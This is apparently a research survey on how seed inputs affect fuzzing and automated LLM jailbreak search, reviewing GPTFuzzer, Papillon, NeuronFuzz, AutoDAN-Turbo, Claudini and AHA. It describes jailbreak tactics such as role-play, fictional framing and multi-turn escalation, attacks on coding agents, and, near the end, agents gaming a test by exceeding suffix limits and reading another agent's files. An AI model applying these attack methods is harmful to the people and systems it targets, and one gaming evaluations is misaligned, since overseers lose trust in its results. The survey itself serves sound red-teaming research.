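Reducing a pool can also remove good seeds. Qian and colleagues wrote a small program that crashes only on inputs beginning with "hello" and checks one letter at a time. They gave afl-cmin three seeds: "abcde", "jello" and an empty string. All three fail at the first letter, so they have the same coverage, and afl-cmin kept the empty string because it was the smallest. Yet changing one letter of "jello" is enough to cause the crash. Starting from "jello", AFL++ crashed the program in all thirty runs, after 135 seconds on average. Starting from the empty string, it succeeded in only nine of thirty 24-hour runs, after about 11 hours on average.

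Their tool, PoCo, looks for such seeds by switching off the checks that block them. With the first letter's check off, "jello" passes the next check and "abcde" doesn't, so the tool can tell them apart. On eight real programs, PoCo kept between 3 and 40 seeds that afl-cmin would have dropped. The extra seeds raised coverage by an average of 0.2 to 51.4 branch transitions, depending on the program, and two of PoCo's settings led to two bugs that the other methods missed. Qian and colleagues call the improvement modest, and PoCo takes extra time to run. Real programs apparently have seeds like "jello", but recovering them usually helps much less than it did in the small example.

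Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RandSet* that existing tools for shrinking a fuzzer's pool of inputs either leave too little diversity or take too long to run repeatedly during fuzzing. They instead choose the smaller pool partly at random.

Even a good seed helps little if the fuzzer rarely uses it. AFL found one SoX bug only with Minset's pool, starting from two files in it. MoonLight had kept three files with similar coverage, but AFL ran only about 2.5 million tests from those, compared with 8 million from Minset's two. Herrera, Friedlander and colleagues traced the difference to the files' names, which affected the order in which AFL worked through its pool.

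### Whether people have to supply the seeds

People made most of the seeds in these experiments, but hardly any were made to find bugs. People took the photos and wrote the PDFs for other reasons, and a crawler collected the files. The files were useful because they contained features of the format that the fuzzer would otherwise have had to discover. Firefox's developers make this point in a passage that Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues quote, and they add that the fuzzer has more work to do where the samples don't cover part of the program.

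Programs can produce some of this material. TIFF files were scarce online, so the team made 40% of theirs by converting other images. Some tools generate files from a grammar, a formal description of what a valid file looks like. Herrera, Friedlander and colleagues also describe SmartSeed, which trains a machine-learning model to produce seeds that reach new code or cause crashes, and SLF, which constructs valid seeds without existing ones, using information from the fuzzer.

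The success of the near-empty seeds still depended partly on human knowledge. For many formats, the researchers had picked or built a tiny file with just enough structure to pass the program's opening checks. When they first tried SoX with a completely empty file, AFL got almost nowhere, so a little knowledge of the file header made a large difference. For fonts, however, they used an essentially blank file, so the poor results on FreeType don't show how AFL would have done from a minimal valid font.

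Better fuzzers need less of this help. The Google suite tests whether a fuzzer can reach the code in libpng that handles one optional part of a PNG image. In the 2021 experiments, AFL started from a near-empty PNG and didn't reach that code in 18 hours. AFL++, which tracks the values that a program compares its input with, reached it in about 20 minutes. But neither fuzzer passed a similar FreeType test that requires a composite glyph, a character built from other characters. A crawled font with such a glyph passed immediately. A PNG seed containing the optional part therefore saved AFL++ only some time, while the font seed gave both fuzzers a glyph they couldn't produce in the time allowed.

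Language models can write seeds in common formats on request, such as a small SVG image or XML file, so they should be able to replace a researcher who writes near-empty files by hand. Replacing a large crawl is harder, because part of a crawl's value lies in odd files that nobody would think to ask for.

Almost any generated seed would look good compared with an empty file. Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues tested this on readelf, which inspects compiled programs. AFLFast covered less than 1% of the code when it started from one line of generic characters, and about 38% when it started from a single ordinary valid file. A more demanding test would compare model-written seeds with a reduced crawl, using the same fuzzer and total budget for both, including the time spent producing the seeds. On readelf, a pool of 366 files, which the team had cut down from 104,737 in two existing datasets, took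 AFL++ to about 60% but made almost no difference to AFLFast. A test with only one fuzzer could therefore mislead in either direction.

### Which findings should carry over to language models

The jump from 1% to 38% probably shouldn't be expected to carry over to jailbreak search. It came from getting past checks that reject malformed files, and a chatbot has no such checks because it accepts any text. Jailbreak search therefore doesn't need much of what a valid seed gives a fuzzer. The composite glyph is a closer parallel to a human-written attack. It's an unusual ingredient that the search would be very unlikely to produce, and its value doesn't depend on how coverage is measured.

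As in the FFmpeg results, how much a seed helps a jailbreak search should depend on how much the search can learn from its failures. A search with a yes-or-no judge is much like AFL without coverage feedback, so it should depend more on good starting prompts than a search with a graded judge does. Researchers who test human seeds with only one search method therefore won't learn how useful human seeds are in general.

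Large pools should be an even bigger burden in jailbreak search, because each trial is slower and costs more. If a team collected 10,000 old jailbreaks and tried each one 20 times to average out the model's randomness, it would use 200,000 queries before making any mutations. The team would need to shrink the pool first, which is the step where fuzzing methods depend most on code coverage. Set cover uses a table with code branches as its columns, and a language model has no such branches. A tester could use tactics or types of harmful request as the columns instead, but the reduced pool would then be only as good as those labels. The tester could also easily discard the equivalent of "jello", a prompt that the model refuses but that would work after one small change.

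There are reasons other than coverage to do a separate run without seeds. It needs few resources, may find easy failures sooner, and gives the team something to compare the seeded run with. The comparison should leave out any failure that the seeds cause before the search has changed them. Otherwise a pool of old jailbreaks will score well for the same reason that PHP's regression tests did.

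## Human-written prompts as starting points for jailbreak search

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was one of the earliest attempts to apply fuzzing to jailbreaks. The team modelled it on the fuzzer AFL, using human-written jailbreaks as seeds in place of sample files. Its targets were chatbots from 2023, so its success rates are out of date. But the team also ran the same search from four different sets of seeds, and the differences between those runs are still informative.

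### How GPTFuzzer works

The seeds are 77 templates that people had shared online. Each template sets a scene or gives the model a role, and leaves a slot for any harmful question. Yu and colleagues left out templates that a person would have to rewrite for each question, and they condensed multi-turn attacks into a single turn. The pool therefore represents only human-written jailbreaks that are easy to reuse.

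In each round, GPTFuzzer picks a template and asks ChatGPT to change it in one of five ways: write a new template in a similar style, merge it with another, add sentences at the front, shorten it, or rephrase it. GPTFuzzer then puts the question into the new template's slot and sends the result to the target model. It adds the new template to the pool if the attack works and discards it otherwise.

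To choose the next template, GPTFuzzer keeps a family tree in which every new template hangs below the one it came from. It starts at the top and moves down to whichever child has the highest score,

*r̄* + *c*√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r̄* is the child's average reward so far, *n* is the number of visits to it, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours templates that have done well and the second favours ones that the search has neglected. Yu and colleagues added two rules to stop the search from pouring everything into one family. It sometimes stops partway down the tree, and it gives smaller rewards to templates further from the original seeds. These details mattered. In one test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the five best templates broke 87% of questions (that is, got the model to answer them) when GPTFuzzer used the tree, and 55% when it picked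 templates at random.

The team made the judge by training RoBERTa, a small language model, on 7,700 ChatGPT responses they had labelled by hand. On questions it hadn't seen, it matched the human labels 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4. However, all of those responses were ChatGPT's answers to the original 77 templates. The judge may have been less accurate in the seed experiment, where it had to label another model's responses to altered templates.

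### Good seeds, bad seeds and all of them

Yu and colleagues first tried every template unaltered on 100 harmful questions. For every question, at least one template drew a harmful answer from ChatGPT, and the same was true of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, so a fuzzer could add little. Llama-2-7B-Chat was more resistant. The templates worked on 54 of the 100 questions, and 47 of the 77 templates never worked.

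The team then ran GPTFuzzer against Llama in two tests, using four starting sets. In the one-question test, it attacked each of the 46 unbroken questions separately, with up to 500 queries per question. In the 100-question test, it had 50,000 queries to find templates that worked on as many of the 100 questions as possible.

| Starting set | Templates | Questions broken, out of 46 | Average queries per question | Share of 100 questions broken by the five best new templates |
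|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five most successful | 5 | 46 | 22 | 96% |
| All that had ever worked | 30 | 45 | 106 | 90% |
| All | 77 | 43 | 178 | 87% |
| Those that had never worked | 47 | 21 | 359 | 93% |

In the one-question test, the full set did worse than the five best templates even though it contained them, just as AFL did worse from a full crawl of files than from a reduced pool. Most of the gap probably arose because the other templates took queries away from the best five. Until an attack succeeds, no template receives a reward, so GPTFuzzer spreads its queries fairly evenly over the seeds. Twenty-two queries are enough to try each of five templates four or five times, but trying all 77 that often would take about 350. The full set needed only about half that, so some of the other templates must have helped.

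The average of 22 leaves out the 7,700 queries the team sent Llama to find the five best templates. Spread over the 46 questions, those add about 167 queries per question, which brings the total to slightly more than the full set of templates needed with no selection. Picking the best seeds this way saves queries only if a team then uses them for many more questions.

### Whether budget replaced seed quality

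In the 100-question test, the seeds that had never worked did about as well as the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that the ample budget let them catch up, but the larger budget didn't let GPTFuzzer try more templates. It tried each new template on all 100 questions, so 50,000 queries covered 500 templates, which is also the most it could try on a single question in the other test.

The search could get much more information from those 500 templates, however. In the one-question test, it stopped at its first success, so it never added anything to its pool, and every attempt was one rewriting step away from the human templates. In the 100-question test, a template that worked on even one question joined the pool, and its score was the share of questions it worked on. GPTFuzzer could therefore find a template that worked on an easy question and build on it until it worked on hard ones.

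The two tests also measured different things. The 100 questions included the 54 that human templates had already succeeded on, and Yu and colleagues picked the five best new templates by their results on those same questions. Chance could also explain some of the ranking, since they report no repeat runs. When only the best template from each run is counted, the seeds that had never worked led to a 53% success rate and the seeds that had worked led to 47%, which is hard to explain by seed quality.

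So the experiment is decent evidence that better feedback can make up for weak seeds. It says little about whether a bigger budget can.

### What the experiment leaves out

Every starting set was human-written. Even the 47 templates that never worked on Llama contain role-play, invented scenes and other tactics, so they differ greatly from the near-empty files in fuzzing experiments. Yu and colleagues suspect that some were too weak and that Meta had trained Llama to refuse others. ChatGPT's history makes the second explanation plausible. Between the March and June 2023 versions, the average number of human templates that worked on a question fell from 52 to 22. Yet one blocked template, like "jello", needed only one change to work again, a few sentences added to the front.

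The experiment therefore compares better human seeds with worse ones, and doesn't show how GPTFuzzer would have done without any. It also lacks a control for plain repetition. The team tried each human template once per question, with the randomness in Llama's responses switched off, and then gave the fuzzer 500 attempts. Repetition had worked for Nguyen and colleagues on a closely related Llama model. If Llama's responses were random during the fuzzing, repetition alone might have produced jailbreaks for some of the 46 questions.

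One side result suggests that variety among seeds matters. GPTFuzzer started from three templates that had never worked on ChatGPT and found a single template that succeeded on all 100 questions. On Vicuna, the model that human templates broke most easily, it started from the only template that had never worked, and its five best results succeeded on a little over 65% of questions. With one seed, GPTFuzzer has no other template to merge at the start, and merging was the most effective of its five operations when they were tested separately on Llama. But this is one run on each model, and the single Vicuna template may just have been a poor one.

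Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's main limitation is a lack of variety. Its templates often resemble one another in wording and structure, and the researchers found it hard to get new patterns of attack from it. This is to be expected from a search that mostly finds failures near its seeds, and it means that a 96% success rate could come from many versions of a few old ideas.

### Starting from an empty pool

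*Papillon* (2024) describes a fuzzer that uses GPTFuzzer's search tree but starts with no templates. For each question, a language model first writes up to ten templates from scratch. The fuzzer adds those that work to a pool, then moves on to the questions that are still unbroken. It can attack these with new templates or by adapting ones that worked on easier questions. The total budget is 100 queries per question.

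With that budget, Papillon jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 58% of its test questions and GPT-4 on 80%. GPTFuzzer, which started from human-written templates, managed 38% and 22%. On the face of it, starting from human prompts made the search less effective.

Papillon's instructions, however, use familiar human tactics. One asks the writing model to cast the target in a role, such as a screenwriter or an expert, in a story about defeating a villain. Another asks for a fictional setting whose plot requires the harmful act. A third asks for three opening sentences to be added to a template, and its wording is close to that of GPTFuzzer's instruction for the same task. Papillon acknowledges relying on human knowledge here but calls the reliance minimal.

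The human-written instructions are short, but they had a large effect. Papillon jailbroke Llama on 24% of questions with the role-play instruction alone, and on 50% once it also had the instruction about fictional settings. On GPT-4, the same addition raised the figure from 34% to 46%, and the instruction to add opening sentences raised it to 80%. The model that wrote the templates seems to have mattered less. When two much smaller models replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo as the writer, Papillon still jailbroke GPT-4 on 80% of questions. This suggests that the instructions account for much of Papillon's success, although the small models may also have learned a lot about role-play from their training data.

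*Papillon* includes no run with a neutral instruction, such as a bare request to reword the question until the target answers, and no run with human templates in the pool. Either would have helped separate the effect of the tactics from that of the finished prompts. Some of the paper's smaller differences are also hard to trust. On Gemini-Pro, the success rate was 82% with 100 queries per question but 68% with 150. Extra queries can't undo a success, so chance seems able to move a result by 14 points. Writing templates from scratch before the main search raised the success rate on Llama from 46% to 58%, a smaller change than that. The 58-point lead over GPTFuzzer on GPT-4 is much larger.

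TemplateFuzz also starts without a human jailbreak; its only seed is the developer's default chat template. Shen and colleagues compared it with GPTFuzzer on 50 questions, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 100 queries per question. TemplateFuzz succeeded on 47 questions and GPTFuzzer on 15. But the language model that fills in TemplateFuzz's mutations is given three hand-made examples for each of the five rules, and some of these are also old tactics, such as giving the reply an agreeable opening. TemplateFuzz also changes a part of the input that ordinary users can't normally edit. Its lead may come from that part being less protected, regardless of its seed.

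GPTFuzzer may have been a weak baseline in both comparisons. For the harder questions on Llama, it needed an average of 178 queries when it started from all 77 templates, but 22 when it started from its five best. A limit of 100 queries would therefore stop many searches from the full pool too early. If both comparisons used the full pool, a smaller pool might have closed much of the gap on Llama.

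Both systems still use human tactics, but their designers moved them from the seed pool into the instructions, so a comparison of seeds leaves them out.

### Old templates on newer models

Templates from GPTFuzzer's time are still in use. For *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) took their seeds from a public collection dating from 2023. They had 64 left after removing near-duplicates and setting ten aside to train their scoring system. Of these, 33 use role-play, 14 give the model conflicting instructions, 7 set up a fictional scene, 6 appeal to emotion and 4 discourage refusals.

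NeuronFuzz changes the feedback, and it needs access to the target's weights. It uses neurons whose activity reliably separates harmful requests from harmless ones, even when both use the same jailbreak template. A simple classifier turns the activity of those neurons into an alarm score between 0 and 1. A template that lowers the score seems to weaken the target's detection of harm, even if the target still refuses. On three models, the researchers sorted 4,000 attacks into ten groups by score, and the groups with lower scores nearly always had higher success rates.

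The fuzzer can compute this score before the target generates any output. It finds the three positions in the template that most affect the score, uses a small language model to suggest replacements for the words there, and scores the results. The harmful question stays the same. The fuzzer then uses GPTFuzzer's tree to choose which template to change next.

In one experiment, Xu, Roslan and colleagues kept the 64 seeds fixed and varied the feedback. The target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that the unaltered templates almost never broke. With only a yes or no from the judge, the search succeeded on 4% of questions in 100 rounds. It succeeded on 21% when it used the alarm score but chose which words to replace at random, and on 99% with the full method. The usefulness of the same human prompts therefore depended heavily on how the search used feedback, much as a near-empty file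 was enough for AFL with coverage feedback but nearly worthless without it.

The team also ran two older methods on the same 100 questions. LLM-Fuzzer, a later version of GPTFuzzer, started from the same 64 templates. PAIR uses an attacker model that rewrites its own prompts, without a pool of templates. The table gives the share of questions on which each method succeeded.

| Target model | LLM-Fuzzer, from human templates | PAIR, no template pool | NeuronFuzz, from human templates |
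|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97% | 81% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49% | 37% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48% | 43% | 96% |

LLM-Fuzzer did better than PAIR on three of the five models, by 5 to 16 points, but it had big advantages besides its human-written seed templates. It ran for 500 rounds with GPT-5.4 mini rewriting the templates, while PAIR had at most 90 queries per question and used Mixtral 8x7B, a much older model. For each question it broke, LLM-Fuzzer drew at least ten times as many responses from the target as PAIR did. If the human templates had helped a lot, its lead would probably have been wider. The two methods differ in nearly everything, so the comparison can't settle whether a search needs a pool of human prompts, but it gives little support to that idea.

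The results suggest that small edits can make old human-written templates work on new models. NeuronFuzz mostly swaps single words and punctuation marks, and keeps a template's structure and story. The team tuned templates this way on two open models, then tried the best five on other models without further changes. At least one of the five worked on 98% of questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 29% for Grok 4.5, which came out in July 2026. An old template that the latest model refuses may therefore still be a good starting point for a tester's search.

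Xu, Roslan and colleagues tried no other starting pool, so their results don't show whether a person had to write that seed. NeuronFuzz would suit a test of this well because its small changes keep each attack recognisably close to its seed. A team could run it from the 64 human templates, from 64 that a language model had written without examples or named tactics, and from a bland template that only introduces the question. The runs would have to be long enough to show whether any lead for the human templates lasts.

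## Human strategies and algorithms as starting points

GPTFuzzer and NeuronFuzz both start from finished prompts. A search can instead start from a human-written tactic or attack algorithm, either of which can lead to many different prompts.

A tactic should also be harder to block than a single prompt. A developer who learns of a particular jailbreak can train the model to refuse that text and close variants. If an attacker model can write hundreds of prompts from the same tactic, the developer has to train the model to refuse all of them without also refusing harmless requests that look similar, such as requests for ordinary fiction.

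*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists results that allow a rough test of this. The results cover two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and use HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. One attack sends fixed jailbreaks that people wrote. Another, PAP, uses a language model to write new prompts based on persuasion techniques that people collected. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

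| Attack | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed human-written jailbreaks | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| PAP, new prompts from human tactics | 15.4% | 11.3% |
| PAIR, new prompts without a list of tactics | 46.8% | 35.0% |
| The plain request | 21.3% | 33.0% |

The finished jailbreaks did better than PAP on the older version and much worse on the newer one. Their success rate fell by nearly nine-tenths, while PAP's fell by about a quarter. The newer version also answered plain requests more often than the older one, so by November a known jailbreak worked far less often than asking directly. OpenAI had probably trained the newer version specifically to refuse published jailbreaks. This is only one update to one model, but it fits the idea that a tactic can keep working after the prompts people first wrote with it stop working.

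A tactic also has a drawback, because the attacker model has to turn it into a working prompt and may do this badly. A finished prompt keeps whatever details its writer worked out by trial and error, which may be why the fixed jailbreaks were ahead at first.

### Adding human strategies to a stalled search

AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own library of strategies, most of which are tactics in the sense used here. Its success rates are out of date because the models it targeted are old. The experiment is still useful because Liu and colleagues varied when they introduced the human ideas.

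At first, AutoDAN-Turbo prompts an attacker model to use any strategy. A second model scores the target's responses. When one prompt scores higher than another, a summarising model compares the two, names the change that seems to have helped, and writes a short definition. AutoDAN-Turbo stores this with an example, indexed by the target's response to the lower-scoring prompt. If the target later gives a similar response, AutoDAN-Turbo retrieves the strategies that raised the score most after such responses. The attacker can then use one of them or combine several. If all of them barely raised the score, AutoDAN-Turbo prompts the attacker to try something else.

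Liu and colleagues took seven human-designed strategies from academic papers, including some that hide a request in a cipher or in pictures made of text characters. They added the seven to the search's strategy library either at the start, when it was empty, or after the search had gone 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy. The table gives success rates, with the number of strategies in the library in brackets.

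| Attacker and target | No human strategies | Added at the start | Added after the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B against Llama-2-7B-Chat | 36.6% (73) | 38.4% (82) | 40.8% (86) |
| Gemma 7B against GPT-4 Turbo | 73.8% (73) | 74.4% (81) | 81.9% (85) |
| Llama 3 70B against Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.3% (56) | 36.3% (63) | 39.4% (69) |
| Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% (56) | 90.2% (63) | 93.4% (70) |

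Adding human strategies at the start raised success by at most two percentage points, or about eight of the 400 requests. Adding them after the stall raised it by four to eight points. The largest of these gains is doubtful because the paper gives the success rate for Gemma against GPT-4 Turbo without human strategies as 73.8% in one place and 83.8% in another. If 83.8% is right, the human strategies made that attack slightly worse. The other three gains are between four and just over five points, but the paper reports no repeat runs.

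Liu and colleagues think the later addition helped more because the new strategies had more to combine with. Seven strategies added to an empty library can form only 21 pairs, but adding them to a library of 73 allows another 511 pairs with the existing ones. The library sizes fit this explanation. The final library was seven to nine entries larger after the early addition, roughly the number people had added. It was 12 to 14 entries larger after the later one, so the search had probably created several new strategies too.

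But strategies added at the start stay in the library, so the search should be able to combine them with later discoveries too. A search that people revive after a stall may also get more attempts than one that ends when it stalls.

The results support the earlier prediction that human seeds become more valuable near a plateau, but they don't show that the new ideas had to come from people. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues started with a library of 21 strategies built with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the attacker. When the same model continued attacking, the library didn't grow against any of the seven targets. When any of six other models took over, it grew to between 23 and 35 strategies, and success rates rose by about one to five points over using the original 21 alone. Changing the attacker model could apparently restart a stalled search too. To compare the two sources directly, a test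 could add seven strategies from a different model at the point where Liu and colleagues added the human ones.

### What 33 published algorithms were worth

People can also contribute the search algorithm. *Claudini* (March 2026, since updated) compared coding agents that started with 33 published methods, including their code and test results, with agents that started with only GCG. The second group also had internet access, but nobody told them to look for other methods.

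The task was to make a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, produce ten tokens chosen at random. Each algorithm that an agent wrote could use 15 tokens of input. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the task tests how well the algorithm searches.

The score is the loss that GCG minimises, averaged over the ten target tokens. It is low when the model gives those tokens high probabilities. The paper's general formula is a sum, but its algorithms average over the tokens, and the size of the reported losses fits an average. A loss of zero means that the model is certain to produce the target. A model that gave equal probability to each of 150,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12. Since e^(−loss) is a typical probability for one correct token, the best losses can be converted into percentages:

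| Agent | Starting with 33 methods | Starting with GCG and internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 (89% per token) | 2.12 (12% per token) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 (35% per token) | 6.03 (0.2% per token) |

The gap is much larger for the whole target, because the model has to get all ten tokens right. A loss of 0.12 corresponds to about a 30% chance of producing the whole target, and a loss of 2.12 to a chance of less than one in a billion. These conversions are rough because the reported losses are averages over several targets. They also don't directly measure jailbreak success, since the task involves no harmful request and no refusal.

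The library clearly helped, but Opus did fairly well without it. The best published method had a loss of 3.78 with its original settings and 1.70 after automatic tuning. Starting from GCG alone, Opus beat all the published methods at their original settings, but not the best one after tuning. It still used other human work, including a published method called Probe Sampling that it found online and a small model that it downloaded to help with the search. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

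The agents could probably find many of the library's ideas on the internet, so some of its value must have come from having them ready to use. The agents with the library got working code, a score for every method and the strongest published method as a starting point. They may also have put in more effort, since GPT-5.5 used about 260 million tokens with the library and 154 million without it. The experiment measures the combined effect of the library, and further tests would be needed to separate the effect of the ideas from that of the convenience.

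### Recombining old parts

*Claudini* found that most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and tuning their settings. The best algorithm on the random-token task combined two published methods. The first, ADC, works with a mixture of possible tokens at each position and gradually narrows it down. The second supplied a way to rescale the gradients. An agent using a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently reached the same combination, and its version differed mainly in three settings.

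New ideas were rare and were mostly ways to escape dead ends. One algorithm counted steps without improvement and replaced some tokens at random if the count grew too high. That family of algorithms reached a loss of 0.37 on the random-token task, worse than the best combination. The algorithm that succeeded on 80% of queries against OpenAI's safety filter escaped dead ends with iterated local search, which optimisation researchers had already described in a 2003 handbook.

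Even so, the combinations worked well on a new target. The team tested the algorithms from the random-token task on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best ones succeeded on 100% of the 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned published method. The agents had not attacked that model or worked on prompt injection while developing the algorithms. Like a tactic, a good algorithm can apparently be reused to produce a fresh attack on a new target, although these algorithms need access to the target's weights.

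*Claudini* suggests that its setup may have made the agents less inventive. They had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher might try part of an idea, see where it fails and change course. The paper therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

Alternatively, the library may have discouraged the agents from inventing methods, since combining its parts kept working. The two agents without the library provide little support for this. They had more reason to invent something, but one tuned GCG and the other found a published method.

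### What a search keeps for later use

The results of one search can also be starting points for the next. GPTFuzzer produces prompts, AutoDAN-Turbo produces strategies, and *Claudini*'s agents produce algorithms. AHA, the system in *Agent Hacks Agent* (Mao, Zheng and Wang, 2026), also produces explanations of why an attack works. It attacks AI agents running in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, where a failure is an action such as deleting a customer record.

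Before AHA writes an attack, one language model explains why the target should fail and what result would refute that explanation. Another model writes the attack. After AHA runs it, a third model compares the target's actions with the prediction. AHA keeps an explanation only if at least three tests have confirmed it, including at least one in which the target actually failed. It also requires (*C* + 1)/(*C* + *F* + 2) to be at least 0.6, where *C* counts confirmations and *F* counts refutations. One explanation that passed was that the target would accept a claim of ownership instead of checking whether the user had permission.

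Mao and colleagues then froze the material each system had stored and allowed one attempt per new task. Among the other systems, T-MAP and IterInject store successful prompts, and ReNeLLM stores recipes for rewriting requests. A language model adapted all the stored material, including the prompts, to each task. The table gives success rates against DeepSeek V4 Pro when every system used Qwen-3.7-Max to develop its attacks. AgentHazard tests requests spread over several messages, AgentDyn tests prompt injection, and DTap tests both direct requests and injections.

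| What the system keeps | AgentHazard (90 tasks) | AgentDyn (56 tasks) | DTap (98 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (T-MAP) | 66% | 2% | 50% |
| Prompts (IterInject) | 70% | 5% | 47% |
| Rewriting recipes (ReNeLLM) | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| Strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 58% | 23% | 52% |
| Explanations (AHA) | 70% | 34% | 53% |

Strategies and explanations did much better than prompts on AgentDyn, but prompts did better than strategies on AgentHazard. On DTap, AHA beat AutoDAN-Turbo by a single task. Ideas aren't always better starting points than prompts. The systems also search in different ways, so how they store their findings may not explain the differences. In a wider comparison, AHA led the best rival search by 14.2 points, but it had stronger models than most of its rivals. The ready-made attacks supplied with DTap, each meant for one task, still slightly beat AHA on that benchmark.

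The table doesn't include programs because Mao and colleagues left AutoRISE out of the shared-model comparison. The results therefore don't show whether it is better to keep an explanation than an algorithm.

The explanations often carried over to other models. On AgentHazard, explanations found by attacking one model were on average 88% as successful as those found by attacking the new target itself. They were less reliable on new kinds of task. Explanations from DTap succeeded on only 7.7% of AgentDyn tasks.

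An explanation of why an attack works can also help a developer block more than one prompt. Mao and colleagues wrote patches aimed at the conditions that made each family of attacks possible, then replayed attacks from AgentHazard. Attacks on DeepSeek that split a harmful action into harmless-looking steps succeeded 89% of the time before the patches and 33% after. A new search against the patched system might do better than the replayed attacks, so 33% probably underestimates the remaining risk.

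AHA starts with some human ideas, although its collection of explanations is initially empty. For prompt injection, Mao and colleagues gave every system examples from a public attack competition. For AgentHazard, they specified attacks of three to seven messages that gradually escalate, a known tactic. Some of the human contribution is therefore in the instructions, as with Papillon.

When Mao and colleagues removed AHA's requirement to specify in advance what would refute an explanation, success on new tasks fell by about 13 points on average. They also removed the requirement for repeated confirmation and the regular audit for signs of the search gaming its judge. They didn't test AHA without the competition examples or the escalating format, so the value of that starting knowledge remains unknown.

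### Past and continuing contributions

The *Claudini* results show that agents gain a lot from work people have already published. But once a method is in the library, agents can reuse it without further human effort, so the results don't show that automated search needs people to keep contributing. Showing that would take an experiment in which new human ideas still helped after the agents had used the old ones, and helped more than ideas from another model.

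The dates of the methods give a rough idea of how much recent human work mattered. The best algorithm on the random-token task combined two methods from 2024. The one that reached 80% against OpenAI's filter drew on GCG from 2023, a variant from 2024 and the escape technique from 2003. A separate run produced an algorithm that reached 75% and used a method from 2026. So the main parts of two of these three algorithms were available by the end of 2024. A proper test would give the same agent only the methods published before each successive year. The library is also no longer entirely human, because each agent can build on its own earlier algorithms.

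The best argument for continuing human contributions is that the agents mostly recombined existing components. If developers learn to defend against those components, or if the useful combinations run out, the search will need new ones. AutoDAN-Turbo's stalled runs are a small example, although a different attacker model could also supply new strategies. Cost, which a later section covers, partly determines when a team should bring people back into a search.

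Researchers still intervened during the *Claudini* experiments. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could put the ten target tokens into the 15-token input and get the model to repeat them. This shortcut achieved a very low loss without improving the search algorithm, and it did worse on prompt injection than the best tuned published method. The researchers told the agent not to use it. In another run, GPT-5.5 found the files of a Claude agent working on the same computers and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

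Claude also began to game the test after running out of real improvements, using suffixes longer than the rules allowed and starting new runs from the best suffix of the previous one. Its training loss fell sharply, but performance on new targets didn't improve. In AHA, a language model does part of this supervision by auditing the search every ten rounds. On AgentHazard, with MiniMax M2.7 in Claude Code, removing the auditor barely changed the success rate during the search but cut it by 18 points on new tasks. Auditing therefore seems to matter a lot, but it may not always require a person.

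A company that seeds its search only with published ideas may fix everything the search finds and still be vulnerable to an attacker who starts from a different idea, as with seed B earlier. A person who gives the company an unpublished idea therefore adds something the library can't, even if an agent could eventually have invented that idea.

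## Experiments that compare human and automated attackers

Four direct comparisons of human and automated attackers, published between 2024 and 2026, produced conflicting results on whether people find failures that automated search misses. Human experts won the first by a wide margin. In the second, people who used scripts did better than people who typed. The result of the third depends on whether hundreds of contestants count as one attacker. In the fourth, a program from OpenAI beat people by 84% to 13%. The large improvement in automated attackers over those two years explains only part of the disagreement.

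### Conversations against single messages

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers attacked four defences for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Each person had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer to one of 240 requests from HarmBench. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success.

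The automated attacks were six older methods, including GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, run at HarmBench's default settings. Each had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of the six worked, and two of the six could use the model's internals, which the human attackers couldn't see. Human attackers' success rates were still about 20 to 65 percentage points higher on the three defences with public code. On the fourth, CYGNET, they broke 70.4% of requests. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but with a different set-up, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly.

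The people also had an advantage over the programs because they could hold a conversation. Of their successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% required more than one turn. If the remaining 8% or so applied equally to CYGNET, people broke only about 6% of requests there with a single message, which is also a single-digit rate. That figure probably underestimates human skill, since a red teamer with only one message would put more work into it. Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that limits red teamers to one message.

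Programs can also carry out multi-turn attacks. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code wasn't yet available. Other programs that plan whole conversations, such as X-Teaming, appeared in 2025. AHA also succeeded with attacks spread over several messages, although its researchers had told it to escalate gradually. These programs were tested on different models, so their results can't show how much of the human lead would have remained against them. But they make it hard to credit the whole lead to human creativity. People's main contribution in 2024 may have been the tactic of spreading a harmful request over several turns, which programs could then adopt.

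A successful human attack on HarmBench took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. In a separate test, the red teamers tried to recover hazardous biology from a model trained to forget it. Thirty minutes proved too short, so Li and colleagues removed the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total, or more than five hours for each of the 43 questions. People beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points, but Li and colleagues gave the automated attacks no comparable extension. They say that human red teaming cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and that a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

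### People who chose to automate

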